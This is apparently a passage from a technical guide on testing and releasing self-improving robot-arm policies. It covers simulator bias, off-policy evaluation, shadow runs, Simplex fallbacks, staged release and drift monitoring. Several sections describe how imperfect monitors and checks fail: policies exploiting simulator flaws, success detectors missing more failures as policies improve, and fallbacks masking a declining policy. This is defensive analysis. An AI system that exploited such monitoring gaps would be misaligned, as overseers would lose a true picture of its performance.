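Agreement between simulated and real results on one group of policies may not hold for candidates that an improver selected for their high simulator scores. Suppose the true success rates of 20 nightly candidates have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The simulator's errors vary across candidates with a standard deviation of three points, perhaps because it models friction badly and some candidates depend on friction more than others. The top scorer will beat the average candidate by about 5.9 points in the simulator, but by only 0.6 points on the real arm. More simulated trials won't help, because they reduce only sampling error and this error comes from the simulator itself.

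This simulator could easily have passed a test of agreement with hardware. Its Pearson correlation with hardware would be 0.99 across published policies whose true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, but only 0.32 across the 20 nightly candidates.

Training inside the simulator can make the problem worse, as training against an imperfect success detector does. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on navigation in which policies trained in a simulator may exploit its imperfections. Because of the bias that Quevedo and colleagues measured, a world model trained on the incumbent's recordings may also score the incumbent too low and an unusual candidate too high, which would favour replacing the incumbent even when the candidate is no better. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains policies inside a world model and evaluates them in WorldGym, but it also runs them on *AutoEval*'s real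 arms, which don't share the model's errors.

The concealed audit that Han and colleagues recommend serves the same purpose when it uses real trials. Operators should also run hardware trials of a few candidates that scored poorly in simulation. Otherwise, they will not find out how many good candidates the simulator rejects.

#### Combining simulated and real trials

PPI++, the method that uses a few human labels to correct a biased success detector, can also use a few real trials to correct a biased simulator. The operators run the candidate on a small number of real picks, then rebuild the same starting scenes in the simulator and run it there too. They also simulate many other picks. The simulated success rates on all scenes and on the rebuilt ones replace the detector's two rates in the formula.

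Suppose the candidate succeeds on 88% of 100 real picks. In simulation it succeeds on 80% of the same 100 scenes and on 83% of 5,000 scenes. The real scenes were apparently a little harder than usual, so a weight $\lambda$ of 0.43 raises the estimate to 89.3%. The simulator's general tendency to underestimate success cancels out because it affects both simulated rates.

How many real trials simulation saves depends on $\rho$, the correlation between simulated and real results on individual scenes. With plenty of simulated trials and the best weight, 100 real trials are as informative as about $100/(1-\rho^2)$ real trials without simulation. That is 110 trials if $\rho$ is 0.3, 133 if it is 0.5, and 278 if it is 0.8. A simulator can rank policies well and still have a low $\rho$, because predicting which pouch will slip is harder than predicting which policy drops more pouches.

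Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied this approach to robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). They reported needing at least 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials for the same precision, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.45 to 0.5 in the formula. As with a detector's error rates, the real trials have to be run on the candidate itself.

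### Estimates from the incumbent's logs

Suppose the packing arm's incumbent chooses its grip at random, low on 80% of picks and high on 20%. Low grips succeed 95% of the time and high grips 70%, so the overall success rate is 90%. A candidate would use the low grip on 88% of picks and change nothing else. Operators can estimate the candidate's success rate from the logged picks, without running it, if they give more weight to the picks it would have made more often.

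Each low-grip pick gets a weight of $0.88/0.80 = 1.1$, and each high-grip pick gets $0.12/0.20 = 0.6$. In 1,000 logged picks, the 760 successful low grips count as 836 and the 140 successful high grips count as 84. The total is 920, so the candidate's estimated success rate is 92%.

Statisticians call this importance sampling, and the general task of judging one policy from another's data off-policy evaluation. For a trial with several steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step:

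$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_1(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid o_t)}, \qquad \hat\theta_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i$$

Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the probabilities with which the incumbent and the candidate choose action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$, and $r_i$ is 1 for a successful trial and 0 for a failed one.

For a small change in a single choice, testing on logs can take far fewer picks than testing live. Detecting the rise from 90% to 92% takes about 580 logged picks, while live testing needs 3,200 picks of each version for the same significance level and power. The difference arises because both estimates from the logs use the same picks, so most of the random variation cancels.

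The method works only if the incumbent sometimes takes every action the candidate might take, since no weight can make up for an action missing from the log. The log must also include whatever influenced the choice of action. If staff had switched the arm to high grips for awkward items and the log didn't record which items were awkward, high grips would look worse than they are.

#### Why long trials break the method

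A ratio of 1.1 is harmless at a single step, but the ratios multiply across steps. After 100 steps, the weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. One successful trial with that weight among 1,000 logged trials would add 1,380 percentage points to the estimated success rate. A hundred steps take just over three seconds at 30 commands a second, the rate that Wang and colleagues used.

The weights still average 1, so a few enormous ones mean that nearly all the others are close to zero. If a trial consisted of 100 independent grip choices like the one above, 1,000 logged trials would carry about as much information as 20 trials of the candidate itself.

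Sending commands in blocks reduces the number of steps, but each step is then a choice of a whole motion, described by hundreds of numbers, and two policies may almost never choose exactly the same one. Many current policies also build a motion by refining random noise, so calculating the probability of any particular motion takes a lot of computation. On a packing arm, the method is therefore better suited to occasional choices from a short list, such as which item to pick first, which grip to use or when to retry.

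#### A lower bound instead of an estimate

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns these weighted results into a rule for accepting a candidate. The procedure splits the logs in two, using one part to search for a promising candidate and the other to calculate a lower confidence bound on that candidate's performance. If the bound is above a level the user set in advance, the procedure returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the incumbent stays.

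One of their bounds uses Student's t-distribution:

$$L = \bar X - t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\bar X$ is the average of the weighted results, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the true value lies below $L$. In the grip example, $s$ is about 0.35. With 1,000 logged picks and a $\delta$ of 5%, the bound is 90.2%, so the candidate passes a required level of 90%. With 500 picks the bound is 89.4% and the candidate fails, although the estimate is still 92%.

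The t-distribution is unreliable when a few weights are huge. Thomas and colleagues also used a stricter bound that caps the largest weighted results. Capping can only lower the average, so the bound remains valid, but for long trials it may fall so far that no candidate passes. The guarantee covers only one test on fresh logs, not nightly tests of new candidates on the same stored picks.

Later researchers tried to reduce the variance in several ways. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) starts from a learned model's predictions and reweights only the prediction errors, so a good model leaves little to reweight. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) weights each situation by how often the candidate would reach it relative to the incumbent, which avoids multiplying ratios over a whole trial. Those frequencies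 have to be estimated, however, and errors in the estimates bias the result. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) restricts the candidate instead, requiring it to choose an action exactly as often as the incumbent did wherever the logs contain too few examples of that action.

There is little evidence from physical robots. Quevedo and colleagues note that most work on off-policy evaluation uses simulated settings and makes assumptions that real robots don't meet, such as full knowledge of the scene's state. They consider it more practical to train a world model on the logs, but doing so reintroduces the simulator errors described above.

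Some teams use recordings more simply, by giving the policy stored images and measuring how far its motions differ from the recorded ones. Zhou and colleagues found that this error poorly predicts success on real robots. A policy may reach the same pouch by a different but equally good path. A deviation of a few millimetres at contact can also ruin the grasp while barely changing the average error.

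### Shadow runs

A shadow run tests the candidate on the current items, lighting and camera position. The candidate receives each image at the same time as the incumbent and calculates a motion, which the system records but does not send to the motors.

A shadow run is a good test of everything that happens before the arm moves. It can reveal a missing file, a command above the speed limit, or a delay that appears only when the computer handles live camera data. In the moving-belt example, it would measure the slower candidate's extra 100 milliseconds.

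A shadow run can't show what the candidate's motions would have done. Suppose the candidate proposes to close the fingers 5 mm lower on a pouch than the incumbent does. That grip might have pushed the contents to one side and changed the pouch's shape in the next image. But the arm follows the incumbent, so the candidate's next proposal responds to a scene that the incumbent created. The candidate's mistakes never build up, and it never has to recover from them. This limitation is greatest in contact tasks, where friction and deformation decide the result and no camera image records how an object would have responded to a different grip.

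Operators can still put limits on the unknown part. Suppose neither policy acts at random, and on 92% of picks the candidate proposes the same motion as the incumbent at every step. On those picks, the candidate would have had the same result. Its result on the other 8% is unknown. If the incumbent succeeded on 90% of all picks and on three-quarters of those where the two differed, the candidate's overall success rate must lie between 84% and 92%. The candidate could therefore be up to six points worse than the incumbent, but no more.

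Real motions never match exactly, so engineers have to decide how close two motions must be to count as the same. This tolerance weakens the limits in contact tasks. In Yang and Xu's simulation, a fraction of a millimetre separated a clean grasp from contact with the table.

On the packing fleet, the disagreements occur on 8% of picks, or 128 an hour. Engineers can rebuild those scenes in a simulator, or choose similar items for the candidate's first live trials.

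#### The Governed Capability Evolution experiment

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a release process that includes a shadow stage. The experiment ran entirely in simulation, using an arm with separate skills for grasping, aligning and placing objects. Each new version of a skill went through checks of its interface, permissions, behaviour and recovery routines, then isolated tests with added noise, delays and tool failures, and then the shadow stage. A version that passed took control under monitoring, and the system could roll it back.

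Qin and colleagues planted faults in some of the new versions, such as a changed input format, wider permissions, more aggressive motion or a missing recovery routine. They compared the process with making no upgrades and with installing every upgrade unchecked. The table gives averages over 15 runs with different random seeds, for the last of six upgrade rounds.

| | No upgrades | Unchecked upgrades | Checked upgrades |
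|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Episodes that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

An unsafe activation is a newly installed version that then behaves unsafely. The spread of the results suggests that each run scored either 0% or 100%, so 60% probably means nine runs out of 15. The figure depends on how many faults the experimenters planted.

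On average, unchecked upgrades raised task success by 7.4 points compared with no upgrades, and checked upgrades raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. These averages don't support Qin and colleagues' description of the process as keeping most of the benefit of upgrading. However, the 5.5-point difference between checked and unchecked upgrades could be due to chance ($p = 0.094$).

In a separate test, the initial checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 sound ones. The planted faults matched the properties that the checks measure, so faults that arise naturally in training may be harder to catch. In another test, across three settings ranging from simulation to a workspace shared with people, the process caught every faulty version, but the paper also reports a "false accept rate" of 54% to 64%. These two results contradict each other under the paper's own definition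 of the term. Based on the paper's discussion, the second figure appears to be the share of sound versions rejected.

In five runs, the shadow stage caught 40% of the regressions detected before activation, all of which the isolated tests had missed. These included eight cases per run of unstable retrying, a fault the isolated tests never caught. Qin and colleagues could observe retries because their shadow candidate acted in a parallel simulator, which simulated the results of its actions. On a real arm, a candidate without control can't fail a grasp, so it has no reason to retry. The 40% therefore measures the value of a second, more realistic simulated test. A shadow run that only compares proposed motions would probably find less.

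They also estimated that without the shadow stage, unsafe activations would rise from zero to 6.2%, while task success would barely change. They calculated this from the records of the full process instead of rerunning the whole experiment.

After activation, the researchers added sensor noise, delays and changes in the objects, and tested whether rollback restored safe operation. It did in 79.8% of cases according to the abstract, or 79.6% according to the results table, which covers five runs of 48 attempts each. Rollback failed in about one attempt in five, even though the simulator can restore the physical scene instantly.

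These headline figures are the same in the third and fifth versions of the paper. But the group has substantially revised a companion paper, *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), and withdrawn claims about the system that the code did not support. The companion paper now reports that a safety filter removed 98% to 100% of rule violations on five of six simulated tasks, mostly by replacing the arm's commands with zeros. The arm completed none of the tasks with the filter on. The original measurements did not show this because they counted violations but not completed tasks.

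The companion paper also tested a simulation gate, which ran the candidate and the incumbent for 30 new episodes each and accepted the candidate if its average reward was no more than 10% below the incumbent's. The gate stopped all 12 planted regressions, which the experimenters had made large enough to exceed that margin. It also rejected 22.5% of the candidates without a planted fault. This rate was 0% in two of the four runs and 40% and 50% in the other two. Some of these rejected candidates may have been worse than the incumbent, since ordinary training can also cause regressions, but the experiment did not measure how many.

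## First trials on live equipment: time limits, fallback controllers and staged release

A shadow run can measure how late a candidate's answers arrive, but the delay does no harm until the candidate takes control. The candidate can then do worse than the incumbent, even if it chose better motions in every earlier test, because physical conditions keep changing while it computes.

### How a slow policy loses its advantage

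Suppose the packing arm's hand moves at 1 m/s and the incumbent responds 80 ms after the camera takes an image. A larger candidate chooses better grips but takes 200 ms to respond. If a carton flap springs up in the hand's path, the hand travels 8 cm before the incumbent reacts and 20 cm before the candidate does, plus the distance it needs to brake.

In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how delay affected success in simulation, with 200 episodes per setting. Adding 100 ms of delay cut one policy's success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% when it had to put a bowl on a plate moving at 0.1 m/s. The same delay had less effect when the policy picked a bowl off a moving cabinet, reducing success from 86.5% to 74.0%. With targets that barely moved, even 200 ms changed success by only a few percentage points, so a test on stationary items would not have revealed the problem.

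While a policy computes a robot arm's next commands, the image it is using goes out of date, and the arm may stand still. In one task, the arm has to place a bowl within 3 cm of the centre of a moving plate, which travels 2 cm in 200 ms. Engineers can avoid the pauses by letting the arm carry out earlier commands during the computation. At a delay of 200 ms, this raised one policy's success rate at dropping a package into a moving basket from 48.5% to 81.5%, but another's only from 30% to 32%. The best policy also changed with the task and the target's speed. A live trial therefore has to use the speeds and command schedule planned for service.

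Wen and colleagues repeated part of the work on a real arm, with five runs per setting. No run with a stationary target failed. When a small bag moved at 2 cm per second, raising the delay from 267 to 467 ms cut successful runs from three of five to none. Longer delays also reduced success in the simulations, but five runs per setting are too few to establish a success rate.

Agents that use a large general-purpose model for each decision are slower still. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models, each guiding an agent through simulated city streets. When the simulator paused during each decision, the agents reached their destination in 91.3% of episodes, with 3.3 collisions per episode. When it kept running, they arrived in 94.1% of episodes, but with 40.7 collisions per episode. The model with the fewest collisions differed between the two tests.

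The instructions differed between the two tests, so timing may not explain the whole increase. But about 84% of the collisions in the running test happened while the agent was still deciding. Real pedestrians might have walked around a robot that was standing still. When Xu and colleagues gave the models more time to reason, collisions during movement fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per episode, but collisions during decisions rose from 34.3 to 56.1.

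### What the gate should time

A policy's computing time is only part of the delay. *F2F-AP* (2026) divides the total into the time to obtain an observation, the time to compute, and the time the low-level controller takes to act. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the age of the observation behind each action, measured from the camera's capture to when the action takes effect, including time in queues and on the network.

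Average computation time doesn't show the occasional long delays that can leave a robot without commands. A robot that computes while it moves relies on a reserve of planned commands. In tests of *DynamicVLA* (2026), extra delay reduced success only once that reserve ran out. Suppose each block of the packing arm's commands covers one second, and a candidate takes 300 ms on average to produce the next block. By the time a block arrives, its first 300 ms are out of date, which leaves 700 ms of useful commands. If one computation in 100 takes 900 ms, the arm runs out of commands for 200 ms. At an average of 300 ms per computation, this happens about every 30 seconds, or roughly once per pick.

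*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) gives worst-case timings for a neural network controlling a real pendulum. Each control cycle had a deadline of 4 ms. In 10,000 measurements, the full path through the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, so every cycle met the deadline, the slowest by only 0.02 ms. Those measurements cover 40 seconds of operation. By the rule for zero accidents, they are compatible with a miss rate of 3 in 10,000, or four to five missed deadlines a minute.

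Before a live trial, an agent should have to meet limits on its longest delay, its share of missed deadlines and its longest run of consecutive misses. Engineers should measure these over hours of work, with every camera and logging program running. The measurements apply only to the computer they were made on. For one policy, Wen and colleagues found that 99% of computations finished within 132 ms on an older graphics processor, and within 18 ms on a newer one with faster software.

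### Learning on one body and running on another

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026, Reinforcement Learning Journal) tested learning on a physical robot in real time. The small robot uses three motors to work an ordinary Atari joystick, and a camera records the game, which runs at 60 frames a second and doesn't pause for the robot. About 165 ms pass between a change on the screen and the joystick's response, not counting the time a neural network would take to choose an action.

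The robot improved at all six games by learning directly on the hardware, in runs of five and a half hours. Javed and colleagues repeated each game at least four times, for about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene.

Javed and colleagues then tested policies with six hours of experience on two robots of the same design, the one each policy had learned on and a second one. The policies performed worse on the second robot in all six games. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. In two of the games, they let the policies continue learning on the second robot, and performance improved.

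A candidate that passes on one packing arm may therefore do worse on the next. The phone-packaging policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* did work well on robots that had contributed no training data, but it had learned from many robots, and packaging may need less exact timing than Pong. Operators can test for this on their own task by running the first live trials on several arms.

Operators could also let each arm keep learning, so that it adapts to its own slack and delay. The 16 arms would then run 16 versions, all slightly different from the one that passed the gate. If operators allow this, they should save each arm's weights on a schedule and test them as new candidates.

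### The Simplex arrangement

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a way to replace control software in a running plant even if the new software contains errors. Engineers commonly protected plants by running copies of one program on several computers and following the majority. This makes upgrades awkward, because the old majority outvotes the new software if only a minority of the computers are upgraded, and a bug can bring down the plant if the majority are.

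Their alternative, Simplex, pairs the new software with a simpler, trusted fallback controller that takes over when the machine approaches a monitored limit. Nesti and colleagues used it on their pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm has to keep upright.

1. **Untrusted controller.** A neural network reads the angles and speeds of the rod and arm and proposes a motor command. It has no direct access to the motor.
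2. **Fallback controller.** A simple formula computes a correction from the distance between the current state and the upright one. It runs under a separate real-time operating system, isolated from the network's software.
3. **Boundary.** Before operation, engineers estimate the states from which the fallback can still bring the rod upright. With $x$ for the current angles and speeds, measured from the upright position, and $P$ for a matrix that sets the region's shape, they require $x^{T}Px < 1$.
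4. **Switching rule.** A monitor runs every 2 ms. It gives control to the fallback if $x^{T}Px$ reaches 1 or if the network misses its deadline.
5. **Return rule.** The network regains control only when $x^{T}Px$ falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the controllers from alternating rapidly.

When someone pushed the rod hard, the fallback took over, steadied it and handed control back.

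The pendulum also shows that switching off the motor isn't always a safe fallback, because the rod would fall. If the packing arm is holding a glass jar above the floor, its fallback should keep hold of the jar and lower it slowly.

In the original arrangement, the fallback kept control permanently once it took over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added rules for switching back to the neural controller and retrains it after it proposes an unsafe action. This retraining could help a self-improving agent learn from takeovers. But the records must show which controller was active, or the training program will credit the policy with picks that the fallback finished.

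#### Where to put the boundary

The monitor has to act while there is still room to stop. For a hand moving at speed $v$, the distance needed is

$$d = v\,t_{\max} + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e$$

where $t_{\max}$ is the longest delay before braking starts, $a$ is the deceleration, and $e$ is the largest error in the measured position. The table assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s² and leaves out $e$.

| What triggers the stop | Speed | Longest delay | Travel during delay | Braking | Total |
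|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 1 m/s | 80 ms | 8 cm | 10 cm | 18 cm |
| Candidate | 1 m/s | 200 ms | 20 cm | 10 cm | 30 cm |
| Candidate, slowed | 0.67 m/s | 200 ms | 13.5 cm | 4.5 cm | 18 cm |
| Separate monitor | 1 m/s | 30 ms | 3 cm | 10 cm | 13 cm |

An 18 cm boundary that was safe for the incumbent is too small for the candidate at full speed, but it is sufficient again if the arm is slowed by a third. A separate monitor works better still, because the candidate's delay no longer affects the stopping distance. The monitor loses this advantage if it shares an overloaded computer with the candidate or depends on the same late camera image.

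If the obstacle is also moving, the boundary has to include the distance it covers before the robot's hand stops. With the separate monitor, stopping takes 0.23 seconds. A person's hand approaching at 1 m/s would cover 23 cm in that time, which raises the required distance from 13 to 36 cm.

Other machines need a more general version of this allowance. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common one, in which engineers shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the machine's state can change and how long one control step lasts. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the software instead calculates the set of positions a vehicle could reach and switches to the safety controller if that set touches an obstacle.

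Every boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states depends on a model of the machine. Nesti and colleagues varied their model's parameters by 5% in simulation and found no state wrongly marked as recoverable. They did not predict the state one step ahead, because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was already cautious. Leaving out the prediction caused no failures in their experiments, but they advise designers to consider including it. A packing arm brakes more slowly when carrying a heavy item than when empty, so its engineers should measure stopping distances with the heaviest item it will lift.

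### Filters that change single commands

A safety filter leaves the policy in control but alters individual commands, for example by capping the speed or removing the part of a motion that would leave the workspace. The Atari robot has a simple filter that continually checks the current in each motor. If the current exceeds 1.2 amperes, the filter commands the motor to hold its position and cuts the torque for a millisecond. With this filter and smoother motor settings, Javed and colleagues ran the robot for weeks without significant wear. The policy kept learning throughout but could not override the filter.

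A filter can also remove violations by stopping the arm from completing its task. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin and colleagues tested a filter that discarded the entire command whenever the hand came within 8 cm of a forbidden zone. It removed nearly all violations on five of six simulated tasks, but success was zero on all six. The zone was only 10 cm across, but it sat in the middle of the workspace, and the margin enlarged it to a 26 cm square that the arm had to cross to do its job.

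Qin and colleagues ran 50 episodes of each task with the filter and 50 without it, and injected unsafe commands in both conditions. The filter discarded between 75% and 100% of all commands, depending on the task. This discard rate is better evidence that the filter stopped the robot than the zero success rate is, because five of the six tasks had no successes even without the filter. Untrained policies controlled the arm in four of those five. On the sixth task, success fell from 2% to zero, a difference of one episode.

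The sixth task used two arms, but the filter checked the position of only one, and violations fell by just 34.9%. In the original experiment, a programming fault also gave the filter a fixed position inside the forbidden zone instead of the hand's real position, so the filter blocked every command. Nobody noticed because the experiment did not count completed tasks.

Engineers would have caught both faults by checking that the limits allow a motion known to be good and that the position given to the filter matches the robot's own reading. For the packing arm, they could replay 1,000 successful picks from the incumbent's logs through the filter before connecting it to the motors. The filter should leave nearly all of the picks unchanged.

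### How a fallback can hide a worsening policy

A filter that blocks everything visibly lowers the completion rate. A good fallback can make that rate harder to interpret because it finishes some of the work itself. For example, if the packing arm's fallback completes 80% of the picks it takes over and the policy gets worse over four weeks of nightly updates, the completion rate may show only part of the decline.

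| Per 1,000 picks | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback took over | 20 | 200 |
| Completed by the fallback | 16 | 160 |
| Completed by the policy alone | 884 | 740 |
| Total completed | 900 | 900 |
| Success rate on picks without a takeover | 90.2% | 92.5% |

The overall success rate stays at 90%. The success rate on picks without a takeover even rises, because the fallback now takes the difficult ones. Only the numbers of takeovers and unaided completions show that the policy is getting worse. If the fallback then failed, or met an item it couldn't handle, the operators would discover the decline all at once.

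Each version's report should therefore give unaided completions, assisted completions, takeovers, altered commands and safety violations, all divided by the same number of attempts. Operators also need to know how much time is lost to takeovers. If a normal pick takes 36 seconds and a takeover doubles that, each arm's output falls from 98 picks an hour in week 1 to 83 in week 4.

The monitor sometimes triggers a takeover when none is needed. Dong and colleagues advise reporting these false interventions and the resources used in recovery alongside completions. Staff can estimate the share of takeovers that are false by reviewing a random sample. Without that estimate, an engineer might reject a sound candidate because a boundary was badly placed, or loosen a good boundary because takeovers seemed too frequent.

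### Raising exposure in steps

Sha and colleagues proposed that new software start under built-in safety checks and close monitoring, and that engineers reduce these safeguards as the risk falls. Operators of a physical machine can also limit what the candidate may do. The settings below are examples for the packing arm, not values from a standard.

| Limit | First setting | Later setting | Condition for raising it |
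|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.25 m/s | 1 m/s | Stopping distance, measured at the new speed with the heaviest item, fits inside the boundary |
| Force | Light grip, sturdy items | Normal grip, all items | Staff open 300 packed cartons and find no crushed contents |
| Workspace | Centre of one bin | Whole bin and carton rim | No unplanned contact near the current edge, and the filter passes known good picks there |
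| Hours | Two hours by day | Overnight | Delays stay within limits for a full shift, and the fallback handles a deliberately unplugged camera and a stalled computer |
| Supervision | One person beside the arm | One person for several arms | The monitor would have caught every case in which the person pressed stop |
| Share of the fleet | One arm | Four arms, then 16 | Interleaved trials on several arms rule out a loss larger than the operators accept |

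The first three limits mainly reduce the harm from a single mistake. Halving the hand's speed, for instance, cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. The others reduce how many mistakes happen before someone intervenes. If a candidate crushes 1% of items, one supervised arm damages about one item an hour, while 16 unsupervised arms damage 192 in 12 hours.

Success at one setting is weak evidence of success at the next. A 200 ms delay allows 5 cm of travel at 0.25 m/s and 20 cm at full speed, and the policies tested by Wen and colleagues worked despite delay until the target moved faster. Each step therefore needs new trials, with the number of trials and the conditions for returning to a lower limit fixed in advance. It also helps to raise one limit at a time, because an engineer who raises speed and force together won't know which change caused a failure.

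A canary release gives the candidate control of a small part of the fleet or workload, such as one arm, before the rest. A small share limits the damage but slows detection. Ruling out a five-point loss takes about 565 picks per version, which is more than 11 hours of work if one arm alternates between candidate and incumbent, and about three hours if four arms do.

#### Cooling Google's data centres

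Google took a similar path with data-centre cooling. In 2016, it began using a system from its AI laboratory DeepMind that recommended cooling settings, and human operators decided whether to apply them. By 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly, under the operators' supervision. DeepMind described the arrangement that year in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*.

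Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict the effects of possible settings. The system discarded low-confidence actions and chose among the rest to save energy within safety limits. The local control system then checked the chosen action against the operators' own limits. Operators could exit AI control at any time, returning the plant to its conventional rules. They also restricted the system to a narrower range than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability.

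Energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when DeepMind's system took direct control, and about 30% better nine months later. Other changes at the plant may account for some of the gain, since the comparison was with past performance. DeepMind did not report how often the conventional rules took over, so readers can't tell how much the system relied on its fallback. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in later live trials at two commercial sites.

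Cooling is also an easier case than packing. The controller has minutes to decide, so a delay of 200 ms makes no difference, and the plant already had a fallback that had been in use for years. A packing arm can break a jar in a fraction of a second, and its engineers usually have to build and test the fallback themselves.

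## Detecting deterioration after release

A version can pass every test and a staged release, then perform worse in service. Suppliers change their packaging, finger pads wear down, and a gate of a few hundred trials may have missed a loss of two or three points. Operators have to keep measuring performance after release, find out whether the software caused any drop, and decide in advance how large a drop should trigger an alarm.

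### What to record

Every measurement needs the version, the arm, the item type and the time attached. Without them, engineers can't compare picks made under similar conditions.

| Signal | Packing-arm example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Failures per 100 picks for each item type, from the detector and from opened cartons | A version that fails more often, perhaps on only one type of item |
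| Interventions | Times a person stops, corrects or resets the arm | Problems that staff fix before they count as failures |
| Fallback use | Takeovers per 1,000 picks | A worsening policy behind a steady completion rate |
| Delay | Age of the camera image when a motion starts, including the slowest 1% | An overloaded computer or network |
| Wear | Pad thickness, and motor current during a standard motion | Ageing hardware, or a version that strains the machine |
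| Near misses | Grip force above 90% of its limit | A rising risk of accidents before the first one |

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to trying new software on part of a live service, advises using perhaps a dozen measures at most. Each measure needs a definition of acceptable behaviour. If that definition is too strict, it causes false alarms, which operators eventually start to ignore.

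Near misses belong on the list because they are more common than accidents. Suppose one pick in 200 is a near miss, one in 10,000 damages the equipment, and an update doubles both rates. The cumulative-sum alarm described below would detect the increase in near misses after about 2,600 picks, or 1.6 hours of the fleet's work. It would take about 129,000 picks, or 81 hours, to detect the increase in damage. Near misses give early warning of damage only if the two rates rise together, and an update could cause a kind of damage that no near-miss limit covers.

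Some monitors are designed to predict when a single trial is about to fail. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one that checks for both inconsistent motions and task progress, and can be set up without recorded failures. In simulated and real trials, combining the checks gave earlier and more reliable warnings than using either kind alone. The same work describes a way to trace success or failure rates to particular training demonstrations, which could help engineers investigate after an alarm.

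Engineers should compare any failure monitor with a plain timer. *EgoOddball* (2026) re-examined the data released with Sentinel, a failure monitor tested on a real robot pushing a chair and on two simulated tasks. In its main setting, Sentinel adds up a score at every step, so the total grows with time whatever the robot does, and an alarm is raised when the total passes a threshold. Failed trials also lasted longer than successful ones, and on the chair task every failure was longer than every success, so a timer alone could tell them apart. On a packing arm, a monitor that mostly tracked time would flag slow picks that succeed and miss an item dropped in the first second.

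The success detector also needs watching, because it can miss a growing share of failures as the policy improves. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm place a cube in a tray while an unchanged vision-language model judged the results. Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. Some of the failures were "hovers", in which the arm was still holding the cube above the tray floor. With training, hovers that the model wrongly passed fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts, but the share of hovers that it passed rose from 31.1% to 50.0%. A larger share of the remaining hovers were below the tray's rim, which could hide the gap under the cube from the camera.

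Training used the simulator's record of the true outcome, so the policy had not learned to exploit the model. More than half of the increase also appeared when Guan and colleagues refitted the controller to all its attempts, successful or not, so learning from successes explains only part of it. Whatever the cause, an error rate measured at release goes out of date, so staff need to keep auditing random picks.

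### Separating drift from regression

Suppose the packing arm's new version succeeded on 90% of picks in its first week and now succeeds on 82%. The operators kept the previous incumbent on four of the 16 arms, and its success rate fell from 90% to 84% over the same period. The part of the fall that belongs to the update is

$$(82 - 90) - (84 - 90) = -2 \text{ points}$$

The other six points come from drift. Rolling back the remaining 12 arms would recover about two points, and engineers would have to look for the causes of the rest in the bags, the cameras and the finger pads.

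After 1,000 recent picks of each version, the two-point difference between them has a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way, so the update might have done no harm. The retained incumbent's six-point fall is much clearer, with a margin of about 2.3 points if the earlier 90% was well established. Detecting the two-point difference reliably would take about 5,500 picks of each version, or 14 hours of work by the four retained arms.

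If the operators did not keep the old version running alongside the new one, they could only compare this week's results with last week's. Google advises against before-and-after comparisons, even for web services, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in the measurements.

A comparison between versions cannot detect a decline that affects both equally. Google's automated release checker, described in ACM Queue (2018), tests only whether the new version is meaningfully worse than a control group, not whether either is healthy. The packing arm's operators therefore also need a fixed minimum success rate, such as 80%, below which they investigate regardless of the comparison.

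The retained incumbent is a fair reference only if it works under the same conditions as the new version, so the two should still swap arms regularly and use separate bins, as in the trials before release. Leaving four arms on the incumbent also causes eight extra failures an hour if the new version is two percentage points better.

As with a gate, comparing each new version only with the previous night's version lets small losses add up. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a series of updates to medical software, each slightly worse on one measure and slightly better on another. A rule that compared each update only with the most recently approved version consistently let performance decline, a problem known as bio-creep. Two rules that compared each update with every earlier approved version kept the decline under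 control. A fleet can't keep every old version running, but it can leave one arm on a well-tested version for months.

#### Responding to drift

Some systems detect drift by monitoring how the machine moves instead of how often it succeeds. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes RAPT, which models a robot's normal patterns of movement and detects departures from them, and suggests using such a signal to trigger further learning. Further learning makes sense if the bags have changed permanently. But if someone has knocked the camera, the policy would learn to compensate for the fault, and would then miss once a technician repaired it, perhaps the next morning.

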